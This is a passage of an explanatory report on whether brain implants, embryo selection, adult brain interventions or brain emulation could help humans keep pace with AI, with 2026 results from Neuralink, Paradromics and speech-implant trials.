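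The information that can be decoded from the brain will probably grow more slowly than the capacity of the interface. A new electrode close to an old one picks up much of the same activity, and much of what it records is unrelated to what the person is trying to do. More electrodes can still help, because the signal for an intended word is noisy and spread over many neurons. Angle compares this to a speed camera, which needs a high-resolution photograph to read a number plate even though the plate takes only 8 bits a character. So Zheng and Meister's figure doesn't mean that a crude implant would be enough.

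However good a decoder is, the user still has to confirm what they meant to express. A good decoder might pick up a word someone is only considering, an action they are about to cancel, or an emotion they would rather keep private. Speech implants already have to distinguish what a user is trying to say from what they are silently reading or imagining. As a device decodes more, it also picks up more that the user may not have meant, and the user has to accept or reject it with the same limited attention and working memory as before.

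Typing a 300-word email at 40 words a minute takes seven and a half minutes, and dictating it takes two. If an implant could instantly draft the whole message from a person's thoughts, they would still need about a minute to read it and check that it says what they meant. The implant would therefore be 7.5 times as fast as typing but only twice as fast as dictation. Skipping the check would save the minute, but then nobody would have confirmed that the message is theirs. A chatbot can also draft the email without an implant, from a one-line instruction, and the person would need the same minute to read it.

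Jiang expects better interfaces to bring real gains at first, especially for people with damaged nerves or muscles. Software that predicts the next word can also reduce the number of selections a user has to make. Beyond that, Jiang expects strongly diminishing returns, as the time people take to form and confirm their intentions becomes the limit. Jiang argues that this is likely but gives no measurements showing where the diminishing returns would begin.

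### Getting information in

The case for faster input looks weaker still, because the eye already takes in so much. In the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the retina's output at nearly 10 million bits per second and notes that the brain already has a visual cortex to interpret it. (Zheng and Meister's figure of 100 million is a ceiling for strong stimulation.) He argues that more data would not make people think or learn faster unless the machinery that interprets it also improved. That machinery is nearly the whole brain, so improving it would amount to building an artificial mind. He concludes that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from a computer outside the body, with less risk and expense.

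Bostrom also considers a cleverer proposal, in which the brain learns to use an unfamiliar signal from an implant, much as an infant learns to use its eyes. He replies that a brain that can learn to read a new pattern through electrodes can probably learn to read the same pattern on a screen. An advocate of the implant would have to show that some other part of the cortex learns better from direct stimulation than the visual system does from light.

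Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* (If Anyone Builds It) that screens already carry information from the internet into people's brains, in a format that the visual cortex handles well. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to the person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, rather than just deposit data somewhere in the brain.

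Better visual displays may help in the meantime. *Leverage Laws* argues that AI agents can improve what they show people more than people can speed up their instructions, because a good diagram can convey orders of magnitude more than prose in the same time. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a viewer still extracts only tens of bits per second from a diagram, even though it displays more than prose does, so its main advantage is probably that viewers can quickly find the information they need.

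Nobody knows how to write knowledge directly into a brain, but the amount of data is not the obstacle. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information at the limit of human perception, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A home internet connection of 100 million bits per second could deliver that in about five minutes.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch has hoped that future implants will let people download huge amounts of information and learn "novel skills and facts without even trying". In Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, the science writer John Horgan counters with something Koch had told him earlier, that the neural code is almost certainly not as "simple and as universal as ...". This code is the way activity in neurons represents perceptions, memories and decisions, and it seems to differ between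 species, and between hearing and smell in the same animal. Bostrom adds that each brain develops its own way of representing higher-level ideas, so a pattern that means "democracy" in one brain would probably mean nothing in another.

Skills pose a further difficulty because they aren't only in the brain. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's pattern of cortical activity into a beginner's brain. The pattern would have to suit the beginner's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks a BCI might speed up practice by giving richer feedback, but the beginner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

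Advocates can reply that an implant doesn't need a universal code, because software can learn the code of one particular brain. Output decoders do this by having the user attempt a known word many times and learning which activity goes with it. Examples are harder to get for input. To write a new fact into someone's brain, the software would need to know what that brain looks like once it has learned the fact. The person could provide that example by reading the fact on a screen, but reading it would teach them the fact without the implant.

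If neuroscientists ever find general rules, software might use them to predict the pattern without the lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that AI researchers might take inspiration from half-understood accounts of the brain's formats before biologists could fully understand them.

### Could there be a faster stream inside?

The advocates' best reply is that every rate in Zheng and Meister's table comes from people using their eyes, ears, hands or voice. Cherry's cube solve shows that he took information in about as fast as he got it out, but it doesn't measure how fast he thought in between. Jiang accepts that the measurements are compatible with a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and calls its size an empirical question. If such a stream exists, an implant could in principle read it before the person turned it into words.

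Connections within the brain show that neural tissue can support links with very high bandwidth. Roughly 200 million nerve fibres join the two hemispheres. If each carried 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's figure for a cortical neuron, the total would be about two billion bits per second. The hemispheres exchange signals without putting them into language, and the result feels like one mind, which is what advocates of merger want. Koch has even suggested joining two or more brains "into a single conscious mind" by directly linking their neurons.

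But the hemispheres developed together, adapting to each other's signals from before birth, and no AI system has done that with its user. Even with this enormous internal link, a person still makes choices at about 10 bits per second. Joining two brains, or a brain and a machine, might therefore produce a mind that has much more activity inside it but decides no faster.

A direct link might still be useful, because it could carry things that people struggle to put into words, such as the exact timbre a composer has in mind. It could also pick up signals outside the person's attention. Jiang lists error signals, fatigue and shifts of attention among the things a high-capacity BCI might read, so an AI system might detect that a mathematician distrusts a step in a proof before she can say why. She would not choose any faster, but she and the AI together might catch more mistakes.

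There are two main reasons to doubt that a much faster stream of information is available. One is that conscious thought seems to proceed one item at a time. Zheng and Meister note that people at a party can follow only one conversation, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves in sequence, although examining many at once would give them a great advantage. The other, from Jiang, is that brains evolved to run bodies. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, but their rhythms stayed at similar frequencies, perhaps because muscles kept working at the same speed. This is only an intuition about how gains will scale, and Jiang treats it as one.

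Zheng and Meister can't say what causes the limit, so advocates can still argue that engineers might be able to remove it. A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the cause. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 fruit flies. Zheng and Meister suspect that the spare neurons may handle the constant switching between small tasks, such as checking a mirror and then a road sign, and they want experiments that make people switch quickly.

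To settle the matter, an experiment would have to count a person's choices, not just their neural signals. Volunteers with a high-capacity implant could silently choose a sequence of objects from a list of a thousand, as fast as they could, while software decoded the sequence. To avoid slowing the choosing, the researchers would wait until afterwards to ask about a random sample of the items, and would include false items to catch anyone who agreed to everything. The same people would then do the task aloud. Repeating the silent task with more electrodes switched on each time would show whether the rate of confirmed choices kept rising or levelled off near the spoken rate. A second version would give the volunteers two unrelated sequences at once, to test whether an implant can read parallel trains of thought that speech has to express one at a time.

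Tests of input would need the same care. Researchers could use an implant to teach people 500 invented facts while a control group spent equal time at a screen, then ask both groups questions the next day that required combining the facts. To test a link between brains, they could give two people half the clues to a puzzle each and compare how well they solved it through the link, by talking, or by sharing a screen. Both tests would need a device good enough to compete with these alternatives, but not a theory of the neural code. The 2023 speech implant that Zheng and Meister cite reached 62 words a minute, which is slower than talking.

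A confirmed rate of 100 bits per second would be twice the highest figure in Zheng and Meister's table and would show that Musk was right about the bottleneck. But it would be only ten times their typical rate, so niplav's objection to constant-factor gains would still apply. Even 1,000 bits per second, which would be an astonishing discovery, would keep its advantage for less than seven years if AI systems doubled in ability every year.

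## What can brain-computer interfaces do in 2026?

The best cursor result by December 2026 is 11.32 bits per second, and nobody with an implant has come close to 100. The fastest speech implants convey information about half as fast as ordinary talking, which is still enough for someone who has lost their voice to hold conversations and a full-time job. These devices read the commands that a brain sends to muscles, so they replace a lost hand or voice. It is much less clear what they could add for someone who has both.

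### From neurons to a command

In Arbaugh's operation, as Vance describes it, a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. The threads lead to a device the size of a quarter, which sits in the skull and transmits wirelessly. The system then produces a command in five steps:

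1. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second. Each electrode picks up spikes from the few neurons closest to it.
2. A chip filters out noise and counts the spikes on each channel in slices of a few hundredths of a second.
3. To calibrate the system, the user imagines particular movements, such as squeezing a hand, while software learns which patterns of counts go with each one. The investment firm Social Capital puts this at about 20 minutes for Neuralink's implant.
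4. The software, now called a decoder, converts each new pattern into the movement that the user most likely intends, dozens of times a second.
5. The computer moves the cursor or clicks, and the user watches the screen and adjusts.

A decoder can't reliably determine which way a user is trying to move from one neuron. Suppose the neuron fires 30 times a second when the user tries to move right and 10 times when they try to move left. In 50 milliseconds, it would produce an average of 1.5 spikes for right and 0.5 for left, and since spikes arrive irregularly, the decoder would often choose the wrong direction. A hundred such neurons would produce about 150 spikes for right and 50 for left. Random variation would change those totals by only about ten, so the decoder would almost never confuse them.

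Decoding speech takes an extra stage. As the user tries to talk, the decoder uses the brain's commands to the lips, tongue and jaw to estimate which speech sounds they are attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words, much as a phone corrects typing. Card's *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface* describes a decoder that has a vocabulary of 125,000 words and reads four small grids of needle-like electrodes with 64 channels each. It needs context, so it does worse on sentences of three words or fewer.

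### The cursor record

Neuralink set its cursor record after improving its software. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) summarises the company's post about the work. Over more than two years, Neuralink had collected more than 50,000 hours of recordings from trial participants, mostly without labels showing what the person was trying to do at each moment. It used them to train software that finds recurring patterns by itself and gives the decoder a steadier signal.

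The signal drifts as electrodes shift slightly and the state of the body changes, so a decoder gradually gets worse at reading the same intention. Participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on recalibration, usually ten minutes a day. With the new software, some needed only ten minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its calibration.

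Drift is also a problem for scientists, because a change in the recording can look just like a change in the brain. *NeuroLens* (Zhang, 2026) describes software trained to separate the two kinds of change in recordings from mice and people. The software decoded more steadily over time than earlier methods.

Six of Neuralink's participants beat their personal bests. Three passed the company's old record of 10.39 bits per second, and one of those, P15, reached 11.32. Researchers commonly score target-selection tasks like this as log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds, where N is the number of targets on the screen. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection would count for about 9.8 bits, so 11.32 bits per second would mean about 69 correct selections a minute after subtracting mistakes.

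Neuralink says this is faster than most able-bodied people. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second for ordinary mouse use, so the claim is plausible. But Łysoń warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, and Neuralink is also comparing a record with typical performance. A fairer test would give able-bodied volunteers the same game and as much practice as P15 had.

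Part of the gain may come from no longer imitating a mouse. Neuralink demonstrated a cursor that jumps to the user's intended target without crossing the screen. A hand can't do that, although a finger on a touchscreen comes close. The company also hopes to pool recordings from many people so that a new user could start with little or no calibration, but models trained on pooled recordings have not yet improved live control.

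In August 2024 Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expected rates to reach 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and "maybe" a megabit in five years. To reach a megabit per second by 2029, Neuralink would need to improve its record of 11.32 bits per second about 88,000-fold, and its latest improvement was 9%. Two records are too few to show that progress is levelling off, but both are close to what Zheng and Meister's figure of ten bits per second would predict.

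Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, reports a much higher figure. Its paper *Think Fast* puts the company's Connexus implant at over 200 bits per second, more than 20 times Neuralink's first results. The data come from sheep. According to a conference poster by Paradromics (2026), software identified which tone a sheep was hearing from the activity on 421 channels, at 204 bits per second in one animal and 232 in another, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This is a good measure of the interface's capacity, but it isn't comparable to the information rate of a person picking targets, because the sheep weren't choosing anything.

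### Speech implants

Speech implants have improved quickly since 2023. 虎嗅网 compares Neuralink's first speech result with three by university teams, each from a single participant. The table converts only the correct words to bits, again assuming six characters a word and one bit a character.

| Speaker or device | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
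| Stanford implant, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| UC San Francisco implant, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% | 5.9 |
| UC Davis implant, 2026 | 125,000 | 56 | about 1% | 5.5 |
| Neuralink implant, 2026 | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% | 7.1 |
| Ordinary typing | unlimited | 40 | not counted | 4 |
| Ordinary speech | unlimited | 150 | not counted | 15 |

By this measure, all four implants outperform an ordinary typist, but none scores even half as high as an ordinary talker. The conversion overstates the performance of the less accurate devices, because a listener doesn't know which words are wrong. A ten-word sentence contains two or three mistakes at Stanford's error rate, while about one word in 17 is wrong at Neuralink's.

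UC Davis has the strongest evidence, because its participant has used the device for so long. Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling muscles. *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (Space Daily, 2026) reports that he can now talk for twelve hours at a time. In 19 months at home he used the implant for more than 3,800 hours, or about six and a half hours a day. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he produced two million words without researchers present and works full time. The 99% accuracy was measured in controlled tests, so his everyday accuracy may be lower.

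Two million words at 56 a minute would take about 600 hours, or a sixth of the time he had the device running, and a faster decoder would shorten only that sixth. He presumably spent the rest listening, thinking, or using the computer in other ways.

Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute came from one participant with ALS in the first week of use. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the company announced it on social media and at a conference, and did not say how well the result lasted or what the task was. Whether the participant was reading set sentences or talking freely matters a great deal. The trial plans to enrol about six people who have lost the ability to communicate, mainly to count harm from the device or surgery over 12 months. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists its completion date as October 2028.

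Paradromics, which previously tested its implant in sheep, has also begun testing it in people. In September 2026, the company announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used the implant to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. She chose her own words, which is a harder and more useful test than copying sentences from a screen.

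### How many people have a Neuralink implant?

Neuralink said that more than 30 people had taken part in its trials by 25 November 2026, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Other reports give lower figures mainly because they are older. Tesla North reported 21 in January, and BASENOR's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*, a vendor's blog post based on a message on X, reported 26 in June. Some counts also cover only one country, such as UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, which refers to seven people who had surgery at a London hospital between October and December 2025.

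Neuralink has implanted its device in about one person a month in 2026. Social Capital reports a target of 10,000 implants a year by 2030, which would be more than 800 a month.

### Imagined speech and an AI agent

In a prototype from October 2026, imagined speech triggers an agent built on Grok, the AI model from Musk's AI company. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The prototype comes closer than any other device so far to the merger Musk has described since 2017.

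An AI agent could greatly increase what a user gets done. Suppose someone thinks of a 12-word request for a report, and the agent writes 3,000 words. The request contains 72 bits by the same measure as above and takes about ten seconds at 75 words a minute. Dictating the whole report at that speed would take 40 minutes. For a person who can't use their hands, the agent also replaces hundreds of clicks through websites and menus.

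But the agent did that work, and would have done the same for anyone who gave it the same sentence. The implant gives a paralysed person the access to AI that other people already have. An able-bodied person could say the 12 words in about five seconds or type them in 18. If the agent then works for an hour, the choice of keyboard, voice or implant changes the total time by less than half a percent. As agents take on longer jobs, the speed of the request matters even less.

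Imagined speech is also harder to decode than attempted speech. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) reports decoding imagined sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary with between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. An agent may guess what a garbled request means, but it may also act on a wrong guess. The decoder started only after the participant imagined an unusual phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", so that it wouldn't pick up private thoughts. A device connected to an agent that can spend money or send messages would need this kind of safeguard even more.

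### Sending signals into the brain

For vision, the best recent results come from a chip in the eye. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz et al., 2025) reports a trial of a chip two millimetres wide that sits under the retina. A pair of glasses films the scene and projects it in infrared light onto the chip, whose pixels stimulate the surviving cells. The 38 participants had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 tested a year later, 26 could read meaningfully smaller letters than before. This is a major achievement for people who couldn't read, but the chip has only 378 pixels, while a healthy eye has about six million cones.

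Neuralink wants to bypass the eye with Blindsight, an implant for the visual cortex. Musk says it will help even people who have never seen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*. In January 2026 Tesla North reported that Neuralink was still waiting for approval of the device, which would have low resolution at first.

The clearest example of a two-way interface involves touch. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher et al., 2021), a paralysed man moved a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When the robot's fingers touched something, other electrodes stimulated the part of his brain that processes touch from the hand. From this simple signal he could tell when he had a grip, as able-bodied people can from their fingers. With it, his typical time to pick up and move an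 object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

Memory is the use most relevant to enhancement. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson et al., 2018) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures. The electrodes were in the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories. The researchers recorded the activity there when a patient successfully memorised an image, used it to model that patient's successful patterns, and stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns during later attempts. Memory performance rose by about 35%.

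The patients still had to look at each image, because the stimulation helped the brain store what it was already perceiving rather than inserting new facts. The method therefore doesn't require writing knowledge in the brain's code, which nobody can read, but it also can't make learning faster than the senses and attention allow. The study was small, and epilepsy often damages memory, so the result doesn't establish that the method would help someone whose memory works well.

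### Reading the brain without opening the skull

Four startups hope to avoid putting electrodes in the brain, but none has yet shown anything that competes with an implant. Aleph and Bridge Neurotech use ultrasound to track blood flow, which rises where neurons are active.

In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed 3D image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) explains that the image required a four-minute scan and a continuous infusion of microbubbles, tiny pockets of gas that reflect sound strongly. Aleph has not decoded thoughts from the image. The company wants to replace the bubbles' signal with the sound reflected by red blood cells. That signal is much weaker, but the company hopes that machine learning on a large collection of scans will recover it.

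Bridge, a company that announced its launch in October 2026 with $13.5 million in funding, plans to make a wearable device. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge's first human study is enrolling healthy adults, who will do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity. Bridge's founder, Will Biederman, developed the chip that Neuralink used in its first implants. He estimates that only about a hundred people have received an implanted BCI, which is a good argument for a device that doesn't require surgery.

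Despite its funding, Merge Labs has so far only announced its plan to use ultrasound and molecules. Subsense is still testing its nanoparticles on mice.

Measurements of blood flow can cover the whole brain, while even a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it, according to Aleph. This coverage could help detect fatigue, doubt or other states that involve many regions. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neurons. If a device could distinguish 1,000 intentions and needed two seconds for each, it would convey 5 bits per second, a third of what speech conveys, so a healthy user could send commands to an AI system faster by talking.

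### Could a healthy person gain anything?

No implant has raised a healthy person's reasoning, memory or learning above normal. Everyone in these implant studies had a medical need, such as paralysis, blindness or epilepsy, and the researchers measured how much of a lost ability the participants regained. Contrary Research describes augmentation as Neuralink's long-term aim, after restoring function.

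Electrical stimulation through the scalp has come closest to enhancement. *Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults with repetitive neuromodulation* (Grover et al., 2022) reports that healthy people aged 65 to 88 remembered more words from a list after receiving weak alternating currents for 20 minutes a day on four days. The improvement lasted at least a month. However, memory has usually declined by that age, so the treatment may have restored part of what they had lost. An improvement of this kind is also far from enough to keep pace with AI.

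An implant would have to benefit a healthy person enough to justify the risks of brain surgery. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* (Rubin et al., 2023) covers 14 people who had implants for a combined 12,203 days. It reports 68 problems related to the device, six of them serious. None involved death, permanent disability or infection inside the skull. That is encouraging for someone who can't move, but zero cases of permanent disability among 14 people is statistically compatible with a true risk as high as 19%. Many more patients will need implants before anyone can tell a healthy volunteer that the risk is, say, below one in a thousand.

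More capacity may also mean more damage. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that every thread pushed into the cortex displaces tissue. The patent, issued in November 2026, describes an alternative in which neurons grown outside the body sit on the surface of the cortex and grow into it. Cameras or electrodes would read the neurons, and light would send signals in. This could add connections without adding wires if it works, but the patent only describes a design.

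Calibrating an implant also takes time. Suppose a healthy person normally points with a mouse at 9 bits per second and an implant lets them match P15's record all day. They would save about a fifth of their pointing time. If calibration took ten minutes a day, they would have to point continuously for 49 minutes a day to make up for it. With ten minutes a week, seven minutes a day would be enough, so Neuralink's progress on drift matters more to a healthy user than its speed record does.

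Implants also degrade and become outdated, and replacing one may require a second operation. Vance says that Arbaugh, as the first recipient, was by definition getting the worst implant Neuralink would ever make. Some of its threads pulled back from his brain in the weeks after surgery, and the company had to change its software to recover the lost performance.

No regulator has approved Neuralink's implant for general use. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, which is a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink says people with ALS may be eligible. Silverman notes that a successful trial would not guarantee approval.

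If the FDA approves Neuralink's implant, it will probably do so for people with paralysis, after weighing the risks against the benefit to them. American doctors may legally use an approved device for other purposes, so a healthy person might eventually find a surgeon willing to implant one. But Neuralink couldn't market it for enhancement without separate evidence that it works for healthy people, which would require a trial in which healthy volunteers agreed to brain surgery.

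## Could genetic enhancement or brain emulation do better than implants?

Parents who use IVF can already pay to choose an embryo partly for its predicted intelligence, which requires no brain surgery on a healthy person. Live Science (2026) lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus among the companies that sell polygenic embryo selection, which ranks embryos by their genes for traits ranging from heart disease to intelligence. Genes affect cognitive ability, so changing them could raise it, which no implant has done for a healthy person. But Musk passed over genetics in 2017 because humans take twenty years to grow up, and that is a reasonable objection.

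Whole brain emulation would avoid that wait, since an emulation would not need to grow up, and it might run faster than neurons. But it is much further from working, and by December 2026 nobody had convincingly emulated even a worm.

### Choosing among embryos

A polygenic score is a prediction based on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the average result. To score an embryo, a laboratory counts how many copies of each variant the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), multiplies each count by the variant's estimated effect, and adds up the results. The clinic can then implant the embryo with the highest score.

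*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much embryo selection could raise IQ. It assumes that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation (SD) of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. A perfect genetic score would give about that SD if common variants accounted for half of the variance in IQ, because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the population. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

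Real scores are much less accurate. Lee and colleagues (2018) studied educational attainment in 1.1 million people and built scores that explained 7 to 10% of the variation in cognitive performance. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024), a survey on the forum LessWrong, cites a later score that explains over 12%. At 12%, the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have an SD of 3.7 points (15 × √0.12 ÷ √2), which cuts every gain roughly in half.

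| Embryos to choose from | Gain in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate | Gain if the score explains 12% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 IQ points | 2.1 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain from selection. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only doubles the gain, and IVF rarely gives a couple more than about 30.

A score can also look more predictive than it is. If children from wealthy families do well on tests, the score may pick up variants that are merely common in those families, which don't help in choosing between embryos with the same parents. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, therefore argues that companies should test their scores on siblings. One recent score, tested on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank database, kept about 88% of its predictive power. At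 that rate, the 5.7 points in the table would fall to 5.

The companies claim gains of about this size. In 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was offering prospective clients an average gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nucleus and Herasight were publicly selling IQ predictions for about $6,000 to $50,000, and quoted the geneticist Shai Carmi's estimate of a gain of three to four points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical blog post, estimates six points and adds that one person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by an average of eight. Parents would probably never notice the gain in one child, but it would show in the average score of thousands of children, where the testing errors would cancel out.

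A child born in 2027 will be 25 in 2052. If machines doubled in ability every year, they would improve about 34-million-fold while the child grew up with an extra five or six IQ points. A prodigy ready for research at 15 would save ten of those years. Faster science could improve the scores, but it can't shorten childhood by much. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

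### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought that making eggs and sperm from stem cells could change this. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits Shulman with describing the method in 2009. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make the next set of embryos. One round might take six months, compared with about 25 years for a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten each round would add under 65 IQ points after five rounds and under 130 after ten.

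Most of the work is still to be done. *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle, and reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first birth from such cells in the mid-2030s. If a laboratory began iterating in 2036, five rounds would take until mid-2038, and the child would be born in 2039 and turn 25 in 2064. In surveys, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that IVF was about as unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

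Benson-Tilsen wants people whose problem-solving ability is seven standard deviations above the mean. If ability followed a bell curve that far out, only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so there would probably be no such person alive today. He thinks humanity needs such people to work out how to build AI safely, and he is confident that engineering eggs, sperm or embryos would produce them.

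His calculation starts with a genome whose score is ten SDs above average. A score that explains a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation with IQ of about one third, so ten SDs of score should give 3.3 SDs of IQ, or 50 points. The arithmetic is right, and the assumed accuracy is consistent with published scores. But researchers estimated the score's weights from people with ordinary mixtures of variants, and nobody knows whether the effects would still add up in a genome unlike any that has existed. By this calculation, his target of seven SDs would take either a much more accurate score or 21 SDs of selection.

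One proposed bottleneck for genetic enhancement is getting the right chemical marks onto a cell's DNA. Eggs and sperm carry these marks, which control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right ones to develop healthily. Biologists don't fully understand what the marks should be, or how to give them to a cell that a laboratory has selected or edited.

Editing could change an embryo's genome directly, so neither parent would need to carry the best variants. *Embryo editing*, an essay on gwern.net, uses older genetic data to estimate that 15 edits would add 6.35 IQ points and 30 edits would add about 14. Those totals apply to an embryo with the worse version of every variant. An average embryo already has about half of the better versions, so it would gain about half as much. Editing may also target the wrong variant, because one that predicts IQ may have no effect itself and only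 sit near another that does. Changing only the first would add nothing, while selecting an embryo that carries it usually brings the second too.

Mistakes in genetic enhancement would take a long time to discover. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a post about funding this kind of research, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that reproductive genetics can help only future children and is harder than engineering to refine through repeated attempts. If genetic edits caused illness in middle age, doctors might not find out until the 2070s.

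### Changing an adult brain

Benson-Tilsen also considers methods for people who are already alive. He starts with "Algernon's law", which says that if a simple change to the brain could make people more intelligent without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. The name comes from the mouse in a Daniel Keyes story whose raised intelligence doesn't last. He accepts that there are ways around the law, since modern people have plentiful food and electricity and have aims other than passing on their genes. Still, the argument is a reason to doubt any pill that is supposed to make healthy people much cleverer.

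The proposal with the largest potential gain is to edit genes in adult brain cells. Doctors would have to get the editing machinery into billions of neurons and make many changes in each without damaging the rest of its DNA. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit on the gain is two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults and many cells would not receive the edits. In a comment on the LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade*, Shulman similarly says that much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development.

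No trial has tested that limit. In 2025 American doctors treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed to correct a single letter of DNA in his liver, which takes up injected particles much more readily than the brain does. Even if the optimistic figure is right, a 45-point gain would take an average adult to a level that about one person in 740, or roughly 11 million people, already reaches. A superintelligence would by definition far exceed the best of them.

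Drugs do far less. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled trials of single doses. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance by 0.12 SDs, and methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, by 0.21. If IQ rose by the same fraction of an SD, it would be two or three points higher until the drug wore off. Amphetamine had no clear effect.

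In *Not so smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested the same three drugs on a harder task. Forty volunteers had to choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, they worked longer and tried more combinations, but the quality of their effort fell and they were no more likely to find the best answer.

Results for stimulation through the scalp are mixed. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions of weak direct current in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Grover and colleagues (2023) combined more than a hundred studies of alternating current, the kind that helped older people remember word lists, and found modest to moderate improvements. Most of these tests measured attention, memory or similar skills soon after treatment, so they don't show that anyone became better at solving hard problems in general.

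Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs, brain training and most stimulation as "weaksauce", without citing trials. The evidence supports him on drugs and direct-current stimulation. His dismissal would be too quick if he were trying to help people whose memory is fading, but he isn't. *FAQ*, a LessWrong post on why he prefers strong methods to weak ones, says it is already hard to find good reason to think any method raises general intelligence. A method that did might well be capable of more than a weak effect.

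He is more interested in electrodes that would connect parts of the brain to each other. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, so he suspects that it matters for intelligence and that artificial fibres could add to it. No programmer would need to know the neural code, because neurons would exchange signals directly with other neurons. But he thinks a major effect would require more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which would make a hundredfold increase in connections hard to justify.

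### Copying a brain into a computer

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation as one that produces those outputs through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

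Making one takes three kinds of work:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them finely enough to show individual synapses. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
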